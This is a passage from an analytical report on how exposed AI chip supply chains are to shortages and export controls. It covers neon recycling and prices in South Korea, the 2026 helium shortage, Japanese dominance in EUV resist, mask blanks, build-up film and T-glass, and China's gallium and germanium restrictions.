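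Samsung planned to meet 75 percent of its neon needs with recycled gas starting in 2025, according to KED Global's *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing* (2024). If both companies reached these rates across all their fabs, South Korea would need about a quarter as much new neon, and the two POSCO plants could supply a much larger share of that amount.

The financial case for recycling neon is weaker than SK Hynix suggested. The company expected one fab to save 40 billion won (about $30 million) a year, based on 2022 neon prices. At the average import price in 2023, the saving would be about $3 million. A recycling system may still be worth having as insurance against another shortage, but high neon prices alone will not give companies a lasting reason to run one.

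### Prices after the shock

KED Global gives its import prices per litre, but the table below treats them as prices per kilogram because they match the customs data only in that unit. The February 2023 figure comes from *Semiconductor "cold wave" and the impact of localization in South Korea*, a Korean press report that a Chinese gas vendor reposted. The 2023 average is the total value of imports divided by the total quantity.

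| Neon imported by South Korea | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 2021 average | $58 |
| January–March 2022, from China | $350 |
| June 2022, from China | $2,900 |
| 2022 average | $1,612 |
| February 2023 | $54 |
| 2023 average | About $163 |

The price of neon fell by 98 percent in eight months, while Ukrainian plants were still closed. Domestic neon and other new supply contributed, but the weak chip market probably mattered more, because prices had soared even though the POSCO plant had been running since January 2022. The average price in 2023 was still nearly three times the 2021 average.

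### Did China replace Ukraine as the weak point?

For a time, South Korea relied heavily on China, which provided 80 to 100 percent of its rare gas imports in 2022. The trade-data site OEC puts the value of those imports at $447 million, up from about $21 million the year before, though its category also includes helium. In Elsner's 2018 count, China had 43 percent of the world's crude neon plants and 52 percent of the world's neon purification plants.

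South Korea could still buy Chinese neon in 2022, though at high prices. Beijing could have restricted sales but apparently did not. Steel mill closures before the Olympics had already tightened the world's supply, for reasons unrelated to chips. Buyers that depend on Chinese neon are therefore exposed to China's steel policy as well as its foreign policy.

Russia, by contrast, tried to use its position. From June 2022 it required special government approval for exports of neon and other rare gases, and it later extended the restrictions on "unfriendly" countries, including South Korea, to the end of 2023. Yet South Korea's rare gas imports from Russia rose about fivefold by value in 2022, to $84.8 million, though much of that increase must reflect higher prices. All the neon that South Korea imported in February 2023 came from Russia. The Russian government either approved the sales or could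 not stop them, and its restrictions disrupted the neon supply far less than its attack on Mariupol had.

The suppliers have since changed again. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by mid-2026 the United States was the largest source of helium and other noble gases for South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. That ranking is weak evidence about neon because it includes helium, which was itself scarce that year. The Ukrainian producer Cryoin also planned a plant in South Korea with a local partner, JI Tech.

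POSCO built its second plant with a Chinese supplier, Zhongtai Cryogenic Technology of Hangzhou. *POSCO to foster rare gas business with Zhongtai Cryogenic* (KED Global, 2023) described Zhongtai's separation technology as crucial. Zhongtai sold the venture about $25 million of purification equipment and agreed to supply up to $7 million of crude gases, including neon, in 2025 (Tang, *China's Zhongtai to Supply USD7 Million in Rare Gases*, 2025). If China cut off the crude gases, the plant could still purify what POSCO captures at its own steelworks, though it might run below capacity. Lasers will need the same neon for the next generation of chips, so the plant does not depend on its Chinese partner for new recipes, unlike a resist plant, which depends on its parent in Japan for them.

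## What has the 2026 helium shortage done to chipmaking?

The Iran war cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium supply in March 2026. Chipmakers have since paid more for the gas and changed where they buy it, but by early December nobody had documented any lost output of AI processors, memory or other chips. Weak chip demand had helped fabs through the neon shortage of 2022, but in 2026 memory makers were already struggling to keep up with AI orders.

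### From gas field to fab

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in the same rock as natural gas. Air contains only about 5 parts per million of helium, so a plant would have to process about 190,000 cubic metres of air to get one cubic metre of helium, more than three times as much air as neon requires. Qatar's natural gas is roughly 0.04 percent helium, about 75 times the concentration in air.

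The liquefied natural gas (LNG) industry also does much of the work of separating helium from natural gas. An LNG plant cools natural gas to about −160°C to liquefy the methane for transport by tanker. Helium is still a gas at that temperature and ends up in the plant's waste gas. Two of Qatar's three helium plants extract helium from this waste gas, according to Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*. This makes helium cheap to produce where LNG is already sold, but helium production stops when LNG production stops.

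Fabs use helium to cool the wafer during etching, which can happen hundreds of times per wafer. They also use it to flush out toxic residue after chemical washes, carry deposition gases and find leaks. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab need it. Memory production and TSMC's CoWoS packaging are among the processes that use the most helium, according to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026), a digest of press reports. Making an AI accelerator therefore requires helium for the processor, memory and packaging.

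Suppliers ship helium as a liquid, cooled to about −269°C, in insulated containers of about 42,000 litres. Liquid nitrogen in the container absorbs the heat that leaks in. Once the nitrogen boils off, the helium warms, turns back into gas and becomes dangerous to store. The industry consultant Richard Brook estimated that chipmakers can keep only about a month and a half of supply as a liquid, according to *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). Helium stored as a gas lasts longer, but it leaks through seals at 0.1 to 1 percent a month. Gas companies use salt caverns in Texas, Germany and Russia for large, long-term stocks.

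### How the world lost Qatar's helium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. Days later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, which shut the only sea route out of Qatar. Iranian attacks on Ras Laffan, the port where Qatar liquefies its gas, led state-owned QatarEnergy to halt LNG production in March, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026). Another strike that month damaged the helium lines.

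The closure of the strait probably removed more helium from the market than the strikes did. When tankers can't leave, the LNG storage tanks fill up and the plants have to stop. QatarEnergy said the strikes damaged 17 percent of its LNG export capacity and expected repairs to take three to five years, according to TrendForce's *Under Qatar’s Shadow* (2026). If helium output fell in proportion, the damage would have removed about 5 percent of world supply and the closure the other 25 percent. The share lost to damage could be larger, because Iran also hit the helium lines.

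Before the war, producers could supply about 15 percent more helium than buyers wanted. Allowing for that spare capacity, Phil Kornbluth, a consultant whom most of the coverage quotes, put the net shortage at about 15 percent. A lack of containers made the first months worse, because the world has only about 2,000 and some 200 were stuck in the strait when the war began.

Supply has returned slowly. A ceasefire in April depended on safe passage through the strait, and in June QatarEnergy was ready to restart LNG production, according to Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month*, but the war escalated again in July. Sergie (2026), in *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge*, reported that at least 20 Qatari LNG shipments got through between early September and 20 October. Cailian Press (2026), in *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍*, a Chinese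 report on helium prices, said in October that helium production had partly resumed but traffic through the strait was still far below its pre-war level. On 5 December Qatar's energy minister promised to restart the damaged LNG units by mid-2029, ahead of schedule, according to Cabral (2026), in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*.

### Who depended on Qatar

| Buyer | Source of helium before the war | Stocks reported in March and April 2026 |
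|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Qatar, nearly 88% of rare gas imports | TSMC: over two months |
| South Korea | Qatar, 64.7% of helium imports | Four to six months |
| Japan | United States about 60%, Qatar about 37% | Until early May |
| China | At most 15% from its own production; much of the rest from Qatar | n.a. |
| Intel and Micron | Mostly the United States | n.a. |

The Taiwanese share comes from *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) and covers other rare gases as well as helium. In March, TrendForce relayed an estimate that only about 30 percent of Taiwan's helium came from Qatar. The New York Times, however, reported that most of it did, which makes the higher figure more plausible.

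Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare gas imports was 46 percent four years earlier, so it nearly doubled while the strait was open. The world had run short of helium four times in 20 years, yet buyers let their dependence on one supplier grow. American chipmakers similarly kept buying Ukrainian neon after 2014.

Other chip materials were also at risk. South Korea's trade ministry opened a review of 14 chip materials and types of equipment that come largely from the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock*. One of them was bromine, which fabs use to form circuits. South Korea gets 90 percent of its bromine imports from Israel.

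### Prices and rationing

Chipmakers could pay much higher prices for helium, because it makes up less than 1 percent of the cost of a processed wafer. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected the shortage to take about half a percentage point off its margin in each remaining quarter of 2026.

The spot price of helium was about $500 per thousand cubic feet before the war. Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* reports that it rose by up to 40 percent in one week in March and had more than doubled by June. In October, Cailian Press reported both that the price had tripled and that helium was trading at $600 to $1,200. Tripling from $500 would give $1,500, so either one of these figures is wrong or they describe different grades and buyers. Either way, the rise was far smaller than neon's in 2022, when South Korean import prices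 rose about fiftyfold.

Long-term contracts further limited the price increase. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of just over 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

Users outside the chip industry absorbed most of the shortage. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium. If supply falls 15 percent short of demand and chipmakers still get all they want, everyone else gets about a fifth less. Suppliers gave priority to chipmakers and hospitals, and by April they were offering some other customers half their normal amount.

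Scientists had lower priority for helium. *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (Physics Today, 2026) reports that Linde told an imaging centre it supplies at Massachusetts General Hospital that no liquid helium was available for now. Japanese laboratories without equipment to recapture their helium increasingly had to shut down instruments.

### Did any fab lose output?

Seoul's figure of four months of helium stocks and the press estimate of six probably include helium that suppliers had promised but not delivered, as Moody's pointed out, because the liquid keeps for only about 45 days. By the rule from the hypothetical fab, a South Korean fab that lost 64.7 percent of its helium supply and held 45 days of stock would last about ten weeks, as would a Taiwanese fab that lost 88 percent and held two months of stock. Without new supplies, both would have run short around mid-May, or a few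 weeks later if cargoes already at sea arrived.

*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production as of 14 May, ten weeks into the shortage. In June TSMC still expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none. By the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). In November Sophia Hayes, a chemist who follows the helium market, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant shutting down (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

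Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which want to reassure investors and customers. But large listed chipmakers would struggle to hide a serious loss. In 2019, for example, TSMC told investors about its faulty photoresist within weeks. A small loss at a small firm could more easily go unnoticed. Polar Semiconductor, which runs a fab in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had cut its allocation, though it reported no lost production. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called helium an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips, but he was warning about the future (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

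Fabs must have received replacement helium by early summer, even though a chipmaker normally needs months to requalify a supplier. They probably had little to requalify, because Linde, Air Products and Air Liquide already served the large chipmakers and each draw on several sources. Helium is also a single element, so a fab has to check only its purity, while two photoresists can differ in every ingredient.

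Helium storage caverns also helped. World output is about 175 million cubic metres a year, based on US production of about 81 million and Hutcheson's estimate that the US and Canada together produce 46 percent of the total. Chipmakers use about 44 million. Linde opened a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, in 2025 with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet, or 85 million cubic metres, which would meet the chip industry's needs for nearly two years if full. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's estimates that the existing caverns currently hold more than one year's worth.

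### From Qatar to the United States

American helium exports have risen 70 percent since the war began, Cailian Press reported. By July the United States was the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Samsung and SK Hynix accepted higher prices to sign additional long-term contracts with Linde and Air Products, which get most of their helium from the United States.

This leaves Asian chipmakers dependent on another dominant supplier. Wyoming produces 20 percent of the world's helium, according to Marketplace, and the state's energy authority says a single plant there produces most American helium. A fire or a long repair at that plant could remove nearly as much helium from the market as the war did. But the plant is far from any war, and ships don't have to pass through a strait to collect its helium.

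On 23 October the Department of Energy listed helium as its twentieth critical material, which opens federal financing to producers and means closer monitoring of supply, but the United States has not restricted helium exports. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes a senior official who called helium a possible "single point of failure".

Congress ordered the sale of the national helium stockpile in 2013, and the industrial gas company Messer completed the purchase in 2024, so the US government no longer had that supply to fall back on. The US Geological Survey had also dropped helium from its list of critical minerals after 2018 because it considered domestic supply secure.

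### Export bans to protect supply at home

Russia and China both restricted helium exports in 2026, apparently to keep the gas for their own industries rather than to pressure buyers. Russia imposed temporary controls in April. *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (ABC News, 2026) reported that China followed on 10 July with a temporary ban under its Foreign Trade Law, effective immediately and without further explanation.

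China had little helium to withhold, since it produces at most 15 percent of what it uses and exports little. By contrast, it is the dominant producer of gallium and germanium, which it also controls. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expected the helium ban to have little effect on world supply and thought it was meant to protect Chinese chipmakers. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long shortage.

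The bans matter more as a precedent. Two governments banned helium exports within five months of the shortage starting, so Asian chipmakers can't assume that the United States would keep exporting during a shortage that hurt American fabs. For now, the US government has a strong interest in Asian chip production, because American companies buy most of their AI chips from TSMC.

### Recycling, other gases and new plants

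Chipmakers had begun to recycle helium before the war, but estimates of how much they recover conflict. TSMC recaptures 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses on site, according to Hutcheson. TrendForce gives the same rate, but only for TSMC's leading fabs. Mike Corbett of Linx Consulting told Scientific American that chipmakers don't recycle helium at all, because it has always been cheap enough to vent. Corbett is wrong about TSMC and Samsung but may be right about most other fabs.

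Samsung installed a helium recycling system on some lines in April 2025 and estimated that extending it to all of them would cut its helium use by 18.6 percent. For the South Korean fab above, that saving would stretch the same stock from about ten weeks to fourteen. Several Chinese firms are developing systems that could recover up to 98 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*, but recovery rates exclude gas that escapes before it reaches the system.

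Other gases cannot replace helium. Argon and nitrogen carry heat away more slowly, so fabs would process fewer wafers an hour. Hydrogen conducts heat well but is flammable. The main obstacle to using neon is supply, since the world's entire output is only about 1 percent of the amount of helium that chipmakers use. At the average price South Korea paid in 2023, neon also costs about eight times as much per cubic metre as helium did before the war. The physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium, which looks far too high.

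New helium production is harder to arrange than new neon production was. Any country with large steelworks can collect neon, as South Korea did at Gwangyang, but helium needs a gas field that contains it. Blue Spruce Operating plans a helium and gas plant in Wyoming. In December, Oman LNG announced a plant at Sur, outside the Strait of Hormuz, with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year, according to MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026). That is about 3 percent of world output.

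China moved to build a helium reserve in June. By then it could make about 1.2 million cubic metres of ultra-pure helium a year, less than 3 percent of what the world's chipmakers use.

One South Korean trade report estimated that building a new helium facility takes months. That seems optimistic, since South Korea needed 28 months to get its first domestically produced neon into a fab. New plants will also have to compete with Qatar, whose undamaged LNG units make up more than four-fifths of its capacity and can produce helium again as soon as tankers sail freely. The pre-war surplus could then return well before the damaged units restart in 2029.

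## Which materials are hardest to replace in AI chips?

EUV resist, EUV mask blanks, build-up film and low-expansion glass cloth are harder to replace than helium or neon because every maker follows its own recipe. Japanese firms make about 90 percent or more of each. Build-up film looks the hardest to replace, because a capable rival has sold its own film since 2014 and still has less than 5 percent of the market. South Korean firms have come closer to replacing Japanese EUV resist and mask blanks, but only for limited uses.

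### Two kinds of EUV resist

EUV resist has to form a pattern from very few photons, or particles of light. The energy of one photon is:

E = 1240 / λ

E is in electronvolts and the wavelength, λ, is in nanometres. A 193-nanometre DUV photon carries 6.4 electronvolts and an EUV photon about 92, so an EUV dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons as a DUV dose of the same energy. With fewer photons, random variation in the number absorbed matters more. If a patch of resist absorbs N photons on average, the actual number typically differs from N by about √N. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 EUV photons land on a square 10 nanometres wide. If the resist absorbs a tenth of them, the number absorbed varies by about 14, or 7 percent, from one square to the next. This variation roughens the edges of lines and occasionally breaks a line.

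Chipmakers still mostly use chemically amplified resists for EUV, according to LaPedus in *The Latest News In Lithography*, a mid-2026 industry newsletter. In these resists, an EUV photon knocks electrons loose, and the electrons trigger the release of acid. When the fab bakes the wafer, each acid molecule cuts many polymer bonds in turn, which makes up for the shortage of photons. But the acid drifts as it works and blurs the pattern. Resist makers have to balance sensitivity to light against sharpness and smooth edges, and improving one usually harms another. Theory is only a limited guide, since chemists were still studying the basic reactions in 2025 (*Unraveling the Reaction Mechanisms in a Chemically Amplified EUV Photoresist*). The decades of test data that Japanese makers hold therefore matter a great deal, and a competitor can't get that data by analysing a bottle of resist.

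Metal-oxide resists replace the polymer with tiny clusters of metal and oxygen, usually tin. *XUV Induced Bleaching of a Tin Oxo Cage Photoresist* (2020) studied a cluster of twelve tin atoms with short carbon chains attached. In its model, light breaks the chains off, and the bare tin atoms then bond with those of neighbouring clusters. The linked areas no longer dissolve, so they stay on the wafer while the developer removes the rest.

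Tin absorbs more EUV light than a polymer does. If absorption doubled in the example above, the resist would catch 400 photons, and the variation would fall from 7 to 5 percent. The clusters are also much smaller than polymer chains and survive etching better. Stability is a weakness, because the surrounding air can affect the width of a printed line while the wafer waits for development. Chemists were still working on this problem in 2025 (*Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability*).

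LaPedus writes that metal-oxide resists are still not widely used after years of promotion. High-NA EUV machines, which raise the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55, may change that. If k₁ is still 0.3, the smallest detail shrinks from about 12 nanometres to about 7, so each feature receives even fewer photons. Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC are testing both kinds of resist for these machines.

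### JSR, Inpria and the Japanese state

Inpria, the best-known maker of metal-oxide resist, began as an American company, based in Corvallis, Oregon. It raised $31 million in a round led by JSR (Inpria, 2020). SK Hynix and the investment arms of TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested. In 2021 JSR, which already held 21 percent, agreed to buy the rest in a deal that Semiconductor Digest put at $514 million.

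Samsung and SK Hynix gave up their stakes in Inpria, an American resist maker, to Japan's JSR only two years after Japan's export restrictions. Jang, in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*, described the sale as a major supply chain moving to Japan and credited Inpria with more than 90 percent of the market. That share can only be for metal-oxide resist, because Japanese firms made all of the world's EUV resist sales in 2021. The chipmakers probably valued JSR's skill in large-scale production more than independence from it. By August 2022, Inpria was developing a resist for memory chips with SK Hynix, according to JSR's *Inpria Co-Developing Metal Oxide Resist with SK hynix*.

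JSR's purchase of Inpria gave Japan less control than the Korean reaction implied. JSR kept Inpria's headquarters in Oregon (JSR, 2021), and Inpria already had a high-volume plant. American export law covers shipments from the United States, and METI has no more power over them than it had over JSR's shipments from Belgium. JSR did gain the right to decide where to build the next plant and who gets new recipes, and it chose South Korea for its metal-oxide plant.

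JSR also has to share the patents. Lam Research, an American maker of chip equipment, sells a rival "dry" resist, which is deposited on the wafer rather than spun on as a liquid. I-Connect007's *JSR/Inpria, Lam Research Enter Cross Licensing and Collaboration Agreement* reports that in September 2025 the two firms agreed to use each other's patents and dropped their lawsuit. JSR signed a similar deal with the American materials company Entegris in May 2026. If metal-oxide resists take over, Japan would probably need US help to withhold them.

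By then the Japanese state owned JSR itself. Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), a state-backed fund, announced an offer for all of JSR's shares in 2023 and took it private for 903.9 billion yen (US$6.3 billion). JIC said in *バイアウト投資等に係るJICの取組について* (2026) that its purpose was to restructure the chip-materials industry so that the industry could compete abroad. JIC also invested in Shinko Electric, which made 17 percent of the world's package substrates in 2020.

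State ownership added little to Japan's power to stop exports, because METI could already require a licence for any export-controlled resist that JSR shipped from Japan. State ownership does let a government prevent a foreign takeover, merge a company with rivals or pay for a plant that private investors would refuse to fund. JIC had hoped that JSR would lead a wave of mergers, but two years after taking it private, JIC was considering a sale while the AI boom kept prices high, according to Reuters' *Japan state-backed fund considering sale of chipmaking materials maker JSR, sources say* (2026).

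On 9 November 2026 Mitsui Chemicals agreed to buy the photoresist maker JSR for 1.84 trillion yen, including debt. The shares account for 1.39 trillion yen of that, about 54 percent more than the state-backed fund JIC paid, based on figures in DoNews' *三井化学收购光刻胶制造商JSR，总交易价值超1.8万亿日元*. The state keeps a role because the government-owned Development Bank of Japan is putting in 200 billion yen. Loans of 1.64 trillion yen will cover most of the price, according to 日本時事新聞's *三井化学、JSRを1兆8400億円で買収へ* (2026). Owners with that much to repay would have good reason to oppose export restrictions that cause JSR to lose customers.

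### The mirror under the mask

An EUV mask blank is a plate of glass that barely expands with heat, under 40 to 50 or more alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum. One boundary between layers reflects very little EUV light. To make the faint reflections add up, the maker sets the thickness d of each silicon-molybdenum pair so that:

2d ≈ λ

For 13.5-nanometre light, each pair of layers must be about 7 nanometres thick and match the others across the whole plate. A speck on the glass distorts all the layers above it, and the fault can then appear on every chip the mask prints.

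Hoya and AGC, the Japanese firms that dominate EUV mask blanks, depend on American deposition tools. The South Korean company S&S Tech ordered such tools from Veeco Instruments of the United States to make its own EUV blanks, TheElec reported. Jinho Ahn, a professor at Hanyang University, told the outlet that nobody could make EUV blanks without these tools and that most Japanese makers used them too. Washington may therefore have more influence than Tokyo over new suppliers of mask blanks.

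### Film and glass in the package

The substrate under an AI processor connects the chip's tiny contacts to the much coarser ones on the server's circuit board. Substrate makers used to insulate the copper layers by spraying on an ink, but it dried unevenly and spoiled boards. In 1999 Ajinomoto introduced build-up film, which substrate makers could paste on instead (Yamamoto, 2022). Chipmakers buy finished substrates, not the film itself, so a chipmaker that wants a different film has to get its substrate supplier to test it.

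Ajinomoto develops a version of its film for each customer. It sends prototypes of the next film to substrate makers and chipmakers and quickly reworks them when customers complain, so it usually has a film ready when a new chip arrives. Its Japanese rival Sekisui Chemical entered the market in 2014 and had about 5 percent of it in 2022. Large chipmakers disliked paying Ajinomoto's prices, and Yamamoto reported that Sekisui was expected to reach 20 to 30 percent after 2026. But Ajinomoto still had more than 95 percent in September 2026, and its profit margin had risen from 30 percent in fiscal 2018 to over 50 percent, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026). The forecast period has only just begun, but Sekisui's share would have to more than quadruple to reach 20 percent.

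Buyers have put up with this partly because Ajinomoto has been a reliable supplier. Yamamoto found that they cared more about stable supply and quality than price. An export ban would end that stability, so Sekisui's slow progress is better evidence of the technical difficulty than of how hard customers would push for an alternative after a ban.

Glass cloth solves a problem of heat. A material of length L grows by:

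ΔL = α × L × ΔT

T-glass, a glass fibre used in AI chip substrates, expands with heat almost as little as silicon does. Its coefficient of thermal expansion is 2.8 parts per million per degree, compared with 2.6 for silicon and about 5.5 for ordinary glass fibre. Over 100 millimetres, the width of a large AI substrate, a rise of 100 degrees lengthens silicon by 0.026 millimetres, T-glass by 0.028 and ordinary glass fibre by 0.055. A mismatch bends the package and can crack its joints. Nittobo plans a version of T-glass with a coefficient of 2.0 as early as 2028, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). A coefficient below silicon's helps because the copper and resin around the glass expand far more than silicon does.

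Nittobo melts glass, draws it into fine yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth. Weaving is easier to outsource, and Taiwan's Nan Ya Plastics expects to weave 20 percent of Nittobo's special cloth by 2027. Sean (2026), in *What Does Nittobo Do?*, identifies adding new yarn furnaces as the step that delays expansion.

Ajinomoto similarly makes the varnish for its film and outsources most of the rest. Japan could therefore affect cloth and film that other companies finish abroad by restricting only yarn and varnish.

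### Two years of shortage without a ban

AI packages became large enough in 2025 and 2026 to strain the supply of both glass cloth and substrates. Edaily, citing Meritz Securities, reports that a standard panel yields 270 substrates of 830 square millimetres but only 20 of 10,000 square millimetres, the size used in the heat calculation above. Each larger substrate also needs about twelve times as much film per layer, and AI substrates have more layers.

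In November 2025, DIGITIMES reported that Taiwanese substrate makers expected to be 10 to 20 percent short of T-glass in 2026. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium glass cloth for 2026, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*, and Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for a share. AI chips therefore had high priority, as they would in the hypothetical fab that makes its most profitable chips first.

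Nittobo's expansion plans were pushed back to later years, even though it owned the recipe for its glass cloth, its customers had already qualified the cloth, and no government was blocking the expansion.

| Announced | Money | Planned T-glass capacity |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 billion yen | Three times as much by 2027 |
| August 2026 | 80 billion yen committed, including other chip materials | Three times as much by the year ending March 2029 |
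| November 2026 | A further 20 billion yen | 3.6 times as much by fiscal 2029 |

The first plan, reported in Wang and Strom's *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027*, may have given the start date for the new lines rather than the date they would reach full output, so the delay could be smaller than it looks. But Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said in August that "even this expansion will not be enough". In April, TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) forecast that the constraints would last until mid-2027, while Wang's *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (2026) forecast that they would end after 2027. By November the shortage was still getting worse, according to Li's *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (2026).

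Other suppliers have not made up the shortfall. Taiwan Glass, the other large maker of high-end cloth, committed NT$2.25 billion to expansion but was itself short of capacity by June 2026. CENS reported that only Nittobo had the scale, process control and customer approval to supply the most advanced low-expansion cloth.

A ban would do far more damage than this shortage. Suppose a substrate maker holds 12 weeks of cloth and needs two years to find a full replacement. Under the rule from the hypothetical fab, it would lose about 4 weeks of production if its supply fell 15 percent short. If Nittobo stopped deliveries and other suppliers could cover only 10 percent of the substrate maker's needs, it would lose about 82 weeks. Two years is optimistic, because Nittobo itself needs longer than that to triple its output.

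Build-up film differs because Ajinomoto expanded earlier. It opened a new plant in Gunma in 2025 and can raise output further by adding shifts. In June 2026 its chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said the company could meet demand until 2030, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. Building another plant takes longer. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that Ajinomoto announced the land purchase in May 2026, plans to start building in 2028 and expects to open the plant in 2032. Nakamura said the company could open it sooner.

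Finished substrates are in short supply anyway. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, expected the pressure to last through 2028. The cause seems to be shifting from materials to substrate-making equipment, according to Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*. Ajinomoto's near-monopoly has not been the constraint on AI chips so far, though the firm reportedly cut sales to mainland China by 30 percent in August 2026.

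Nakamura also said the company preferred expanding to raising prices, because overcharging could push customers towards designs that avoid the film. Yet a month earlier, Ajinomoto had told substrate makers that prices would rise 30 percent from the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*. The notice is stronger evidence than an interview, and a company that could raise prices this much can't have been very worried about rivals.

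The most promising way to avoid one of these materials is a substrate with a solid glass core. SEMI (2026) calls it a promising candidate for packages that warp, because glass stays flat and can expand at nearly the same rate as silicon. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects glass to supplement build-up film rather than replace it, even if glass enters chip packages by 2028. A glass core would take the place of today's T-glass cloth, so it threatens Nittobo, which makes the cloth, more than Ajinomoto, which makes the film.

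### Does dependence on Japan rise again at 2 nanometres?

South Korea has reduced its reliance on Japan for ordinary materials, but Digital Today argues that the dependence returns as processes get finer. Its main evidence is the number of layers that fabs print with EUV. It reports that this number rises by more than 30 percent between the 3- and 2-nanometre generations and should pass 30 at 1.4 nanometres. UBS's *Japanese companies are likely to continue dominating the photoresist market* forecast in 2022 that far fewer layers would use EUV resist, with five at 5 nanometres and eight at 2. The two sources probably count layers differently, but in both the number rises as processes get finer.

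More EUV layers bring Japanese suppliers more sales, but they don't necessarily give Japan more power. A 5-nanometre line with five EUV layers and a 2-nanometre line with eight would both stop without EUV resist. Japan's share of EUV resist hasn't risen either, because Japan already supplied all of it in 2019. Dependence jumped when fabs adopted EUV that year, and the 2-nanometre generation adds to it only modestly.

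Each new process generation makes it harder for new suppliers to compete, because a substitute that passed its tests on the last process has to pass new ones. For example, Samsung began using Dongjin's EUV resist in a single layer in late 2022, and chipmakers have since begun testing resists for high-NA machines. But AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's in 2025, don't always use the newest process, so a supplier one generation behind could still matter for AI compute.

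Mask blanks are a good test of how hard a material is to replace, because S&S Tech is trying to replace Japanese EUV blanks. The company has made ordinary blanks since 2002 and supplies Samsung and SK Hynix. It began developing EUV blanks in 2020, started building a dedicated centre in Yongin in July 2021 and completed it in October 2025 at a cost of about 100 billion won (US$70 million), according to Asia Economy's *S&S Tech Completes "Yongin EUV-dedicated Center"*.

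DIGITIMES's *Samsung, S&S Tech advance EUV mask localization* reported that the two companies aimed to finish quality certification in the second half of 2025. In early 2026 Samsung was still evaluating the blanks and hoped to use them from the second quarter, at first on only some EUV lines. Even if Samsung met that date, S&S Tech would have taken about six years to get an EUV blank into production, despite 18 years' experience with simpler blanks. If it succeeds, dependence on Japan for this material will fall at the advanced end, contrary to the pattern Digital Today described, but this will happen seven years after EUV production began.

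A move to larger masks could set S&S Tech back. High-NA machines print a smaller area at a time, so a large AI processor may need several exposures that fit together exactly. To avoid this, ASML, TSMC and Samsung want to replace 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones, which would have four times the area to keep free of defects. They aim for a pilot line in 2031 and full readiness in 2033, according to Digital Citizen's *ASML, TSMC and Samsung Push 12 Inch Photomasks*. Every blank maker would have to develop and qualify the new plates, but Hoya and AGC would start with far more EUV experience than S&S Tech.

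## What has China gained by restricting gallium and germanium?

China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the United States cut off its access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions have raised the prices of both metals outside China to several times their earlier levels. They have had little effect on AI computing power, because an AI accelerator is almost entirely silicon. The United States made concessions on chips in 2025, but it did so while bargaining over rare earths, a different group of metals.

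### Licences, a ban and a truce

China's commerce ministry announced on 3 July 2023 that, from 1 August, exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence and would have to disclose who would use the metal. The rules named no country, but *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, found that Chinese customs recorded no further sales of either metal to the United States or the Netherlands. The Dutch had agreed that March to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Japan had agreed to do the same but still received some gallium. *Beyond Rare Earths*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this first step largely a warning shot.

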